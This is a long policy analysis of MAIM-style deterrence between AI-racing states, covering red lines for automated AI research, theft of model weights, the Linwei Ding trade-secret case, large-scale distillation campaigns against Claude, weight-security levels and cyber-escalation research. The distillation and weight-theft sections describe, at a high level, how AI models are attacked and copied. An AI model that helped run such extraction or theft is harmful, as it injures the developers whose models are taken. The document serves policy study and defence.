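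Mazarr finds this reassuring, but it leaves the AI version of the paradox little to explain. The paradox requires a worst outcome that deterrence prevents. If no project ever amounts to a bid for dominance, a threat against such bids can't make anyone safer, and rivals will steal and hack for the reasons they already have. But Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and leaders who wrongly expected a sudden leap might still threaten each other over it.

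Delaney points out that the gap between countries matters, so reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not automatically bring supremacy. He also describes how a leading country could widen the gap without provoking anyone, by gradually adding computing power and enlarging its training runs. If its computing power grew by 10 percent a month, it would roughly triple in a year and grow almost tenfold in two. Rivals might find the total increase alarming but would struggle to identify at what point they should have acted.

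### Automated research as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a recognizable line. They add that a red line, a limit that triggers a response when crossed, does not have to be precise.

In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis gives three conditions for a useful red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to tell when it has crossed, and everyone must know where the line is. He doubts that fully automated research meets them. AI takes over research gradually, and a company trying only to build an AI that programs better will probably also build one that is better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from outside, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers also often improve a model considerably after its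 main training.

Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late, because a country with systems that can automate research may need only days or weeks to turn them to a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time for sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) frame the problem as one of breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Its rivals must detect the attempt and respond within that time. If they needed three months to detect it, two to decide what to do and one to act, they could stop a bid that took eight months but not one that took four.

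The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether red lines for automated research are a good idea. Many expected AI to move gradually from speeding up human researchers, to handling parts of a project under their direction, to carrying out whole cycles of research alone. One interviewee, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. For example, a score on a particular test is easy to check, but a harmless model might exceed it and a dangerous one might not.

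Full automation also makes a poor stopping point, because a project could gain most of the speed without it. Suppose people still do a tenth of the research at their old pace, while AI does the rest almost instantly. The project would then move nearly ten times as fast as before, which is close to the tenfold speedup Hendrycks and colleagues assume for research with no people involved. A government could do this and still truthfully say human researchers were taking part.

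Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague lines by pointing to the law, which often requires people to behave "reasonably" without saying exactly what that means. They note that tax law, which avoids such terms, is particularly fragile. But they reject some lines as too vague, including a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI". In Delaney's military example of a vague line, Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than it would be if it knew nobody would ever fire.

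These examples show that a vague line can deter flagrant violations. They are less helpful for disputes close to the line, where most of the trouble is likely to be. A court can decide what was reasonable after hearing both sides, and the loser usually accepts the result. A government that judged a rival's project unreasonable would itself be a party to the dispute, and the rival could retaliate. The project would also be harder to observe than an aircraft, whose location NATO can see.

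Abecassis would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Rivals could observe these more easily, but limits on them would also prevent much harmless work. Such a line may not last, either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the most advanced work will eventually stop requiring large datacenters as algorithms and chips improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites.

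Governments could probably agree that a huge fleet of AIs building its own successors had crossed the line, if inspectors could see it. But they could disagree in good faith about whether a wide range of less extreme projects were ordinary or bids for superintelligence.

### What a blurred line does to small conflicts

A theft does not itself cross the superintelligence threshold, but it may provoke a maiming attack if the victim thinks the theft is part of a bid to cross it. The less certain the threshold, the harder it is for a thief to predict the victim's response.

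This uncertainty may make states more careful. In the RAND reply to the MAIM proposal, Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near-paranoia. A state that believed its rival was this nervous would hesitate to break into one of its labs. American strategists hoped for a similar effect when they blurred the line between conventional and nuclear war in Europe.

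But a state that does not know where the line is might also try to find out. Suppose it is considering a series of ten thefts, each more serious than the last, and knows that one of them will provoke a maiming attack but not which one. As in the earlier examples, each theft gains the state 6 after ordinary retaliation, and an exchange of maiming attacks would lose it 30. The first theft has a one-in-ten chance of provoking an attack. If it doesn't, one of the remaining nine will, so the second has a one-in-nine chance, and so on.

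| Theft | Chance that it provokes an attack | Expected loss | Value of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10 | 3 | +3 |
| Third | 1 in 8 | 3.75 | +2.25 |
| Fifth | 1 in 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Sixth | 1 in 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Seventh | 1 in 4 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

A state that looks only one step ahead will steal five times and then stop, unless it provokes an attack first. If it knew in advance which theft would provoke the attack, it would stop just short of that one, after an average of 4.5 thefts. Without that knowledge, it commits an average of four. In this example, the uncertainty hardly reduces theft but raises the chance of an attack from zero to one in two.

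The calculation assumes the state is sure that a line exists. If it is unsure, each unanswered theft is also evidence that the rival is bluffing, and the state may grow bolder with each one. This response seems more likely at present, because governments show little sign of believing the threat behind MAIM. The resulting rise in theft might look like the stability–instability paradox, but the paradox requires states to trust deterrence, and these states would be acting on their doubts about it.

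### When the hostile act is also the threat

In a proxy war, a superpower could hurt its rival without moving any closer to nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, spying on a rival's AI developers, tampering with their models and spoiling their training runs are steps on the escalation ladder. A state might do the same things to help its own companies or annoy a competitor.

A rise in such acts after governments accepted MAIM would therefore be an example of the paradox only if it were licensing, meaning that the attackers trusted the threat to keep the victim's response small. It could instead be enforcement, meaning that they were trying to detect or stop a bid.

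Licensed theft and enforcement would also call for different policies. A government that wanted to reduce licensed theft might punish it more harshly or make its own response less predictable. If the thefts were enforcement, the same policy could backfire, because a rival that could no longer see inside a project might assume the worst and attack it. Inspections would then be more useful, since they would give the rival some of the information it was stealing.

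A spy who gets into a lab's network to learn how far a project has progressed can usually copy some of its research as well. Arnold writes that there is "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get there first. The spy's government may use the stolen files for both purposes, with its intelligence agency studying them for signs of a bid and then passing them to a company at home.

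MAIM could also increase theft by requiring weaker security. According to Barnett and Scher, security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. But a foreign government that can enter a network to check on a project can also steal from it. MAIM would then cause extra theft by creating the opportunity for it, even if no state trusted the threat to prevent escalation.

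But a state that took enforcement seriously would have a reason to steal less. Barnett and Scher worry that states could run out of ways to sabotage each other, as each side uses the methods it has and the other repairs the weaknesses. An intelligence agency that found a way into a rival's datacenter would have to choose between using it now for a minor theft and saving it for a crisis. If the theft exposed the weakness to the victim, the agency might lose its best chance to stop a later bid.

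Ordinary theft also makes warnings harder to read. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild sabotage to serve as a signal, but it works only if the victim notices it and understands what it is about. If foreign hackers enter a network every month, the victim may mistake a few damaged files for another routine intrusion. The victim may also mistake a routine theft for a warning of a larger attack.

### Small gains that add up

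Stealing a model can change how soon a country could build superintelligence, whereas the fighting at Kargil left India and Pakistan with the same nuclear arsenals as before. A closer nuclear parallel is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which gave Moscow much of the design for its first bomb. That theft helped end the American monopoly and, in time, make deterrence mutual.

Theft may have a similar calming effect in AI. Delaney notes that if the trailing country can keep stealing the leader's weights until late in an intelligence explosion, a large gap may never open, and the trailing country will have no need to attack. Rendall and colleagues mention the related view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models.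 Better security might therefore make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman add that a state trying to keep spies out would probably concentrate its project in a few places, where a single military strike could do more damage.

The opposite argument is that theft brings the thief closer to the threshold. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the forecasting scenario AI 2027, in which the weights of the model Agent-2 leak to a foreign power and set off a sprint to copy the system and scale it up. A scenario can't show that this would happen, but it describes a plausible motive. The stolen weights will soon be out of date, so the thief has reason to use them quickly.

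Both arguments can be right about the same theft. Suppose the leading country is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival is 18 months away. The rival steals the leader's best model, but it has fewer chips, so the theft brings it only to 14 months. The leader's head start shrinks from six months to two, so the rival has less reason to fear domination, but the leader has more reason to fear the rival, which is now four months closer to superintelligence.

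Denying chips to a rival has the reverse effect. If export controls pushed the rival back from 18 months to 24, it would be less likely to overtake the leader, but the gap between them would grow to a year. The rival would then have more reason to sabotage the leader's project before it was finished.

Which effect matters more depends partly on what the stolen model can do and how many chips the thief has. A copy of a good commercial assistant may save a country some research and give its companies a better product, while a copy of a system that can do AI research on its own could provide the workforce for a bid for dominance. Brundage thinks that foreign governments will be able to steal the leading models but will often lack the computing power to make full use of them, and Delaney suggests that this shortage might keep China behind even if it had the same models as the United States. Theft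 should therefore be most reassuring when the thief has few chips and the model still needs human researchers, and most threatening when neither is true.

This is a serious problem for the paradox, which assumes that small conflicts do not affect the balance at the top. If thefts bring a country steadily closer to the threshold, the stability that made early thefts safe will not protect later ones. A thief that relied on past experience could be badly wrong about the next theft, even if the victim's policy had never changed.

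### Three invented cases

If a leading country and a rival some months behind it have both accepted MAIM, each of the following acts could be enforcement or licensing, depending on the rival's motive.

| What happens | It is enforcement if | It is licensing if |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's spies copy the weights of the leader's newest model | They want to find out whether the model can do AI research alone | A company at home wants to sell a copy, and officials approve because they expect MAIM to keep the response small |
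| Tampered code spoils one of the leader's training runs and costs it six weeks | The rival believes that the run is part of a bid | The rival wants its own product to come out first and expects MAIM to prevent escalation |
| A company in the rival country hires twelve of the leader's researchers | Its government arranged the offers to stall a suspected bid | Its government would have considered the offers too provocative without MAIM |

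In the first case, the leader may know only that a large amount of data has left its network. It could learn more later, for instance if a suspiciously similar product appeared abroad. But even proof that the spies had wanted only to inspect the model would not reassure the leader much, because the rival would still have the copy and could use it if its policy changed. A researcher can use the motive to judge whether this is a case of the paradox, but the leader also has to worry about what the rival can now do.

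The spoiled training run is harder to classify. The leader's engineers would probably suspect an ordinary bug first. If they found the tampering, they might conclude that the attack was commercial, because the model was a programming assistant for paying customers. The rival could honestly answer that a model that is better at programming is also better at AI research. Its officials might have wanted both to delay a possible bid and to help their own companies, without deciding which mattered more.

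A warning would help separate the two. If the rival had privately objected to the training run and threatened to stop it, enforcement would be the more natural explanation. If the rival had said nothing beforehand and denied everything afterward, the leader could not know which limit to respect. The sabotage might still gain the rival six weeks, but it would do little to deter the next run.

Hiring the researchers can be open and legal, and it appears nowhere on the MAIM ladder. The licensing explanation is far-fetched here, since companies routinely recruit from each other and hardly need protection from escalation to make a job offer. Yet hiring them could change the race more than any other act. Twelve people who know how to automate AI research can keep using and improving what they know after better models have made stolen weights out of date. The leader also loses the researchers, whereas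 it keeps its own copy of a stolen model. If it judged its rival only by how hostile each act looked, it might retaliate for the theft and overlook the larger loss.

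## Theft of models and research secrets

A rival can take an AI capability from its developer in three ways. It can copy the model's weights. It can get the code and research behind the model through an insider or by breaking into the developer's network. Or it can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which developers call distillation.

The weights of a model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up three terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry in under seven hours. A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying the developer and can train away its safeguards. But the weights do not reveal what data the developer used or how the training worked, so the thief may be no better at building the next model.

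Code and research secrets can improve every model the thief builds afterward. But the thief still has to train those models, and documents leave out much of what experienced engineers know.

In textbook distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the words it produces, so an outsider has to train its own model on them as worked examples. This teaches the model whatever skills the examples cover, such as writing code or using software tools. It works best for a company that already has a good model to improve.

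None of the three methods supplies chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. In their example of automated research, the leader runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. A thief with the same weights and a tenth of the chips could run 1,000, and any experiments those copies ran would leave fewer chips for running the copies themselves.

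### The Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved hardware and software designs, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said that he began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Someone with these files might get more out of a given number of chips but would still have to buy or make the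 chips.

By early 2023 Ding was setting up an AI company in China while still working at Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official quoted in The Wire China, said other cases show similar behavior but "not quite as blatantly". An agent working for a government would have had good reason to be more discreet.

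In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage charge, which carries a longer sentence, prosecutors must prove that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. Courthouse News reports that Judge Vince Chhabria had settled that point when he refused to dismiss the case. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China match the computing infrastructure of other countries. They also argued that he meant to help two organizations that the Chinese government controls.

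Chhabria did not think this was enough, and in August he threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that no trial evidence indicated Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, and that at most Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

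Ding's theft convictions stood. Amy Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one year less a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated.

The ruling means prosecutors failed to prove a link to the Chinese government beyond a reasonable doubt. It does not clear the government entirely, because a talent program can encourage people to bring technology home without anyone ordering a theft. But the trial produced no sign that any Chinese official weighed the risk of escalation and decided to go ahead, as the paradox would require.

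### Distillation and the Chinese reply

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, in much more detail, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

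| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use and coding by AI agents |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents and the coordination of tools |

DeepSeek attracted the most attention in Washington, but MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges. The whole collection would have cost $2 million if an average exchange produced 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at $25 per million tokens. That length is a guess, but even at ten times the length, the cost would be small for a company that trains large models.

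By autumn Anthropic had made distillation harder. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, explains that distillers most want the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, against 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. Anthropic now restricts access to the full reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. It says the defenses cost it meaningful revenue, because distillers are paying customers.

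Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and measured its own success, so outside evidence is valuable. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with two of the Chinese developers, one of whom said that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation were working better. If that is right, Z.AI had been getting something from distillation that it could not quickly replace.

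Distillation had not been the only source of progress. In late November Z.AI released another model, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times as large. Moonshot was worried about computing power. A new American rule threatened its access to chips in foreign datacenters, and it expected that losing that access would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. So a developer that is good at distillation can still fall behind if it lacks chips.

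China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) carries a statement in which a spokesperson pointed out that Chinese models often come out very soon after American ones and that some are already among the best. This is weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can work on its own model for months, add distilled examples late in training, and release its model soon after the one it copied from.

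The spokesperson also said that many American companies distill Chinese models, which is more awkward for Washington. Americans can often do so without fake accounts, because anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate and widely used training method, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to break its terms of service. Fortune (2026) describes an industry dispute over where theft ends and standard practice begins.

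Anthropic attributes the campaigns to companies. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the White House has gone further, accusing China of distillation on an industrial scale and promising to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. State direction is so far only an allegation. Chinese officials may well have known about the campaigns and approved, but a company that is short of chips and wants to catch up has reason enough to distill a better model without government instructions.

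### Could a state take the weights?

In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from people who had been trusted with a copy. No government or company appears to have confirmed that a foreign state has copied the weights of a leading closed model.

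That is only mildly reassuring, since a competent spy would leave few traces and the victim might prefer to say nothing. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and took details of its research from employees' discussions. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, from the New York Times. OpenAI had not told the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

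*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by a RAND team led by Sella Nevo, provides the usual measure of how well weights are protected. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
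| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The RAND team did not think anyone could reach level 5 at the time, and expected developers to need government help to do so. A state has a large budget, and it can also bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery, and use software flaws that nobody else has found.

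Security has since improved, though against less capable attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard called ASL-3, designed mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic did not promise that the standard would stop a state that singled the company out. One of the new measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying a three-terabyte model would take about five weeks, which would give the company much longer to notice. The standard comes close to the level of protection that MAIM calls for, which would keep out terrorists but not rival states.

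Analysts such as Brundage still expect a determined state to breach developers' security. Delaney thinks American companies probably cannot keep China from following technical developments inside their projects. These are informed judgments, but a test in which a skilled team spent a year trying to steal a developer's weights would be a better measure. A company that failed would have a strong reason to keep the result secret.

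Perfectly protecting a model's weights would not stop distillation, because a developer that sells access to the model is selling the outputs that a distiller needs. The developer can make those outputs less useful to distillers, as Anthropic has, or keep its best models to itself and give up the income.

### How the United States has responded

American companies have closed accounts, and the government has prosecuted an engineer. In October 2026 the State Department also sanctioned Ding's company, along with MiraclePlus, the Beijing start-up investor that had given it seed money, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the sanctions forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or to buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. That could hurt an investor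 that wants American partners, but it does not do China much harm.

Beijing still objected. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling the sanctions "egregious" and promising unspecified "necessary measures."

Washington has held back from harsher steps. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to them. The administration did not go ahead, because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) notes that a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping was approaching. The agencies' case against DeepSeek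 was based on its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, not on distillation. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation either.

American officials seem to have been worried about a trade dispute or a spoiled summit. In the simple model of provocation, g − c − eL, a Chinese company considering distillation faces a small c (some closed accounts and perhaps sanctions) and an e so close to zero that L hardly matters, so it would go ahead with or without an AI deterrence threat.

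### Why the thefts happened

Public accusations of AI theft increased between 2025 and 2026. Theft probably became more common too, though companies were also looking harder for it and had more reason to complain.

The timing does not fit the idea that MAIM encouraged theft. Ding started copying files in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT and almost three years before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM. The large distillation campaigns did come after the proposal, but according to Mazarr, experts in the companies' country do not expect a sudden bid for dominance, so a threat to stop one would hardly have emboldened the companies.

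Other causes explain the increase well. Models became far more valuable, and their developers sold access to them over the internet. American export controls made it harder for Chinese companies to develop models by using more chips, so a method that saved on research and computing became more attractive. Theft also occurs where deterrence between states cannot play a part. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, whom it accused of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot after accepting a job at OpenAI, another California company.

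Ding and the distillers also took material that was more useful for competing than for detecting a bid for dominance, so ordinary competition accounts for both cases. Ding took designs for computing hardware, and the distillers collected examples of coding and tool use, which would help them sell a better product.

Governments have long answered commercial spying with trials and fines. That history alone would lead one to expect a mild response to these thefts, so a defender of the paradox would gain little by replying that the thieves expected a mild response and got one, as the theory predicts.

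The largest theft of scientific secrets in the last century took place without a stalemate to protect the thief. Soviet agents began collecting information on the atomic bomb in 1941, when neither side had one, and continued while the Soviet Union and the United States were allies against Germany. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union took four more years to test a close copy, largely because it had to find uranium and build the plants to turn it into plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet program one or two years. A shortage of chips may delay a country that steals a model in roughly the same way that the shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet Union.

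Western governments responded to Soviet atomic spying by prosecuting the spies. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a spy ring, part of which had been after atomic secrets. Canada arrested the suspects and put them on trial. Britain sentenced Fuchs to fourteen years in prison in 1950, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953. The sentences were far harsher than Ding's, but nobody attacked the Soviet Union over the theft, even while the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had no Soviet retaliation in kind to fear.

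## Cyber intrusion and covert sabotage

Hackers who get into an AI developer's network can damage its work as well as copy it. States have been breaking into each other's computers for decades, and that record is the best available guide to how rivals use such access when something deters them from doing anything worse. The political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke extended the stability–instability paradox to this kind of conflict in their chapter *Coercion through Cyberspace*.

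*Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) argues that a state that cannot safely attack in one way will look for another that no clear threat covers. The Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion of Britain in 1940, so Germany tried bombers and later submarines. Hacking is a more recent option. Destroying a nuclear power's electricity grid would risk military retaliation, perhaps even nuclear retaliation, but stealing files or disabling a company's computers for a few days is much less risky because nobody has set a clear penalty for it. Lindsay and Gartzke therefore expect cyber conflict to be frequent but mild, with deterrence failing in minor disputes "because it 'succeeds' everywhere else".

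*Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, by Gartzke and Lindsay, concludes that cyber operations are better used than threatened, while nuclear weapons are better threatened than used. Nuclear weapons deter because everyone knows about them, but a hacking tool usually stops working once the victim learns of it and can repair the flaw it uses. MAIM relies on hacking to warn a rival that its project has gone too far. This is awkward because a state that proves it can get into a datacenter also shows the owner which flaw to fix.

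### Do nuclear weapons encourage hacking?

*The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* (Hu, 2025), by a US Army lieutenant, argues that hacking has taken the place of small physical conflicts between nuclear powers. Hu points out that most of the states that pose the largest cyber threats to the United States have nuclear weapons. But those states also tend to have large intelligence services, skilled programmers and long-standing quarrels with Washington, any of which could explain the hacking.

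The best-known cyberattacks give the paradox mixed support. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) cites seven as evidence that states are becoming more aggressive. In three of them, both sides had nuclear weapons: North Korea's attack on Sony; its WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals; and Russia's interference in an American election. In the other four, only one side did: Stuxnet, Iran's attacks on American banks, Russia's attack on the Ukrainian power grid, and NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world.

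States don't need a mutual nuclear stalemate before they launch serious cyberattacks on each other. Iran attacked American banks although it had no nuclear weapons to deter American retaliation. But of the seven cases, the two that broke machinery or cut off electricity both hit countries without nuclear weapons, which fits Lindsay and Gartzke's claim that nuclear deterrence limits how severe cyberattacks become. Seven cases chosen for their notoriety cannot establish a pattern, though, and Russia had a simpler reason to attack Ukraine's grid, since the two countries were already fighting.

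The statistical study *Fighting in Cyberspace* offers a different explanation for the growth of hacking. Using data on cyber and conventional disputes, it links a country's aggression online to its internet access. The same economic changes that spread the internet have made conquering territory less worthwhile. On this account, states would have moved from border wars toward hacking even without nuclear weapons. A convincing test of the paradox would have to compare pairs of states with similar internet access, hacking skill and past hostility but different nuclear balances, and few such pairs exist.

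Research on the connection between cyber operations and nuclear crises has other weaknesses. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that much of it rests on unfounded assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. A researcher interviewed for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) said there is plenty of data on cyber operations alone but very little on cyber and nuclear weapons together.

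The history of American cyber forces also suggests that something other than nuclear stability has driven the trend. Healey and Jervis count about 25 people in the first US military cyber command in 1998, more than 900 by 2011, and 6,200 in 2018. The United States, Russia and China could all retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout that period. Because that ability stayed almost constant, it cannot explain a 250-fold increase, although it may have helped keep the resulting conflict mild.

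### Why hacking has seldom led to war

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute and found that few sought a dramatic or decisive effect. Attacks generally neither led to further attacks nor deterred them. In their introduction to the essay collection *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), Chesney, Shires and Smeets describe a scholarly consensus that states mostly conduct cyber operations below the level of armed conflict.

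Governments often choose hacking because it is less provocative than the alternatives. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computers instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis call this effect a pressure release. Cyberattacks can have this effect because they usually kill nobody, do temporary damage, and can stay secret. The attacker can deny the attack, and the victim can pretend not to have noticed it, as Washington did with the Soviet pilots over Korea.

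A cyber operation against a well-defended target can also take months or years to prepare, so it may not be ready when a crisis breaks out. Its effects are uncertain, and the attacker may lose a valuable source of intelligence by carrying it out. Healey and Jervis credit Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan with the argument that these drawbacks make cyber operations poor tools for escalation. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke had already argued that cyberwar alone cannot conquer territory and can rarely coerce anyone.

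Other scholars worry that a victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack because, as Lindsay and Gartzke note, the same methods serve both. Someone who enters a power company's network to study it could shut it down later. Ben Buchanan calls the result the cybersecurity dilemma. A state breaks into a rival's networks to protect itself, and the rival finds the intruders, assumes the worst, and responds with more intrusions of its own. An intruder in an AI developer's network might be there to find out how many chips a training run uses, or to ruin the run.

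Healey and Jervis think that whether hacking has a calming effect depends on circumstances. In a severe crisis, when war already looks likely, each side may want to use its cyber tools early, because they work best by surprise and the other side may soon find and block them. A state that had tolerated intrusions for years might then treat a similar one as the start of a war. They accept that cyber conflict has been stabilizing so far, but think this will last only if the next few decades resemble the past few. A race to superintelligence that both sides considered decisive would be very different from the conditions of those past decades.

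### Experiments on escalation

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested in 2019 whether Americans respond differently to a cyberattack than to a conventional or nuclear attack that does the same harm. Healey and Jervis report that people were far more reluctant to escalate after the cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider concluded that there is a firebreak between hacking and physical force. Their respondents were members of the public, who may restrain a president but do not decide how to retaliate.

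Jensen and Valeriano gave 400 people briefing papers about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. Just over half were students in advanced politics courses, 100 were in the military, and 40 worked in government. They varied whether Purple seemed to be using cyber operations and whether the participants could use them too, and gave each version to 100 people. A few people in most groups were undecided.

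| Is the rival hacking? | Can participants hack back? | Prefer to calm the crisis | Prefer a proportional response | Prefer to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 |

Only 20 of the 400 participants wanted to escalate. When there was no sign of hacking by the rival, access to cyber options raised the number who wanted to calm the crisis from 28 to 57. When the rival was already hacking, which is closer to the situation of American and Chinese AI companies, the options made almost no difference. Both invented states had nuclear weapons in every version of the experiment, so it cannot show whether nuclear deterrence was the reason for the restraint.

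*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an online survey of 800 people in which respondents also showed some caution, choosing to limit escalation about 43 percent of the time. But the result seemed to depend on the type of government the states in the scenario had. In a separate game set in a weak and corrupt country, players running the government used hacking mainly against domestic opponents, who responded by leaking the government's secrets.

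*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame in which 580 players faced a crisis where each side might be able to hack the other's nuclear forces. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who believed they could disable the enemy's weapons, because that confidence led them to attack more aggressively. MAIM depends on states having similar confidence that they can disable each other's AI projects, which could make them quicker to sabotage if real governments behave like the players.

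### Working out who did it

A cyberattack is harder to trace to its source than a missile, because a hacker can route it through several countries and copy another group's methods. The victim may also be unsure whether an attack occurred. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces these uncertainties and several possible attackers.

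Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes a surprising finding that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. Sandeep Baliga explains that if the United States has reason to suspect Russia, it will tend to blame Russia for the next attack as well, so China or even France can attack with less fear of retaliation.

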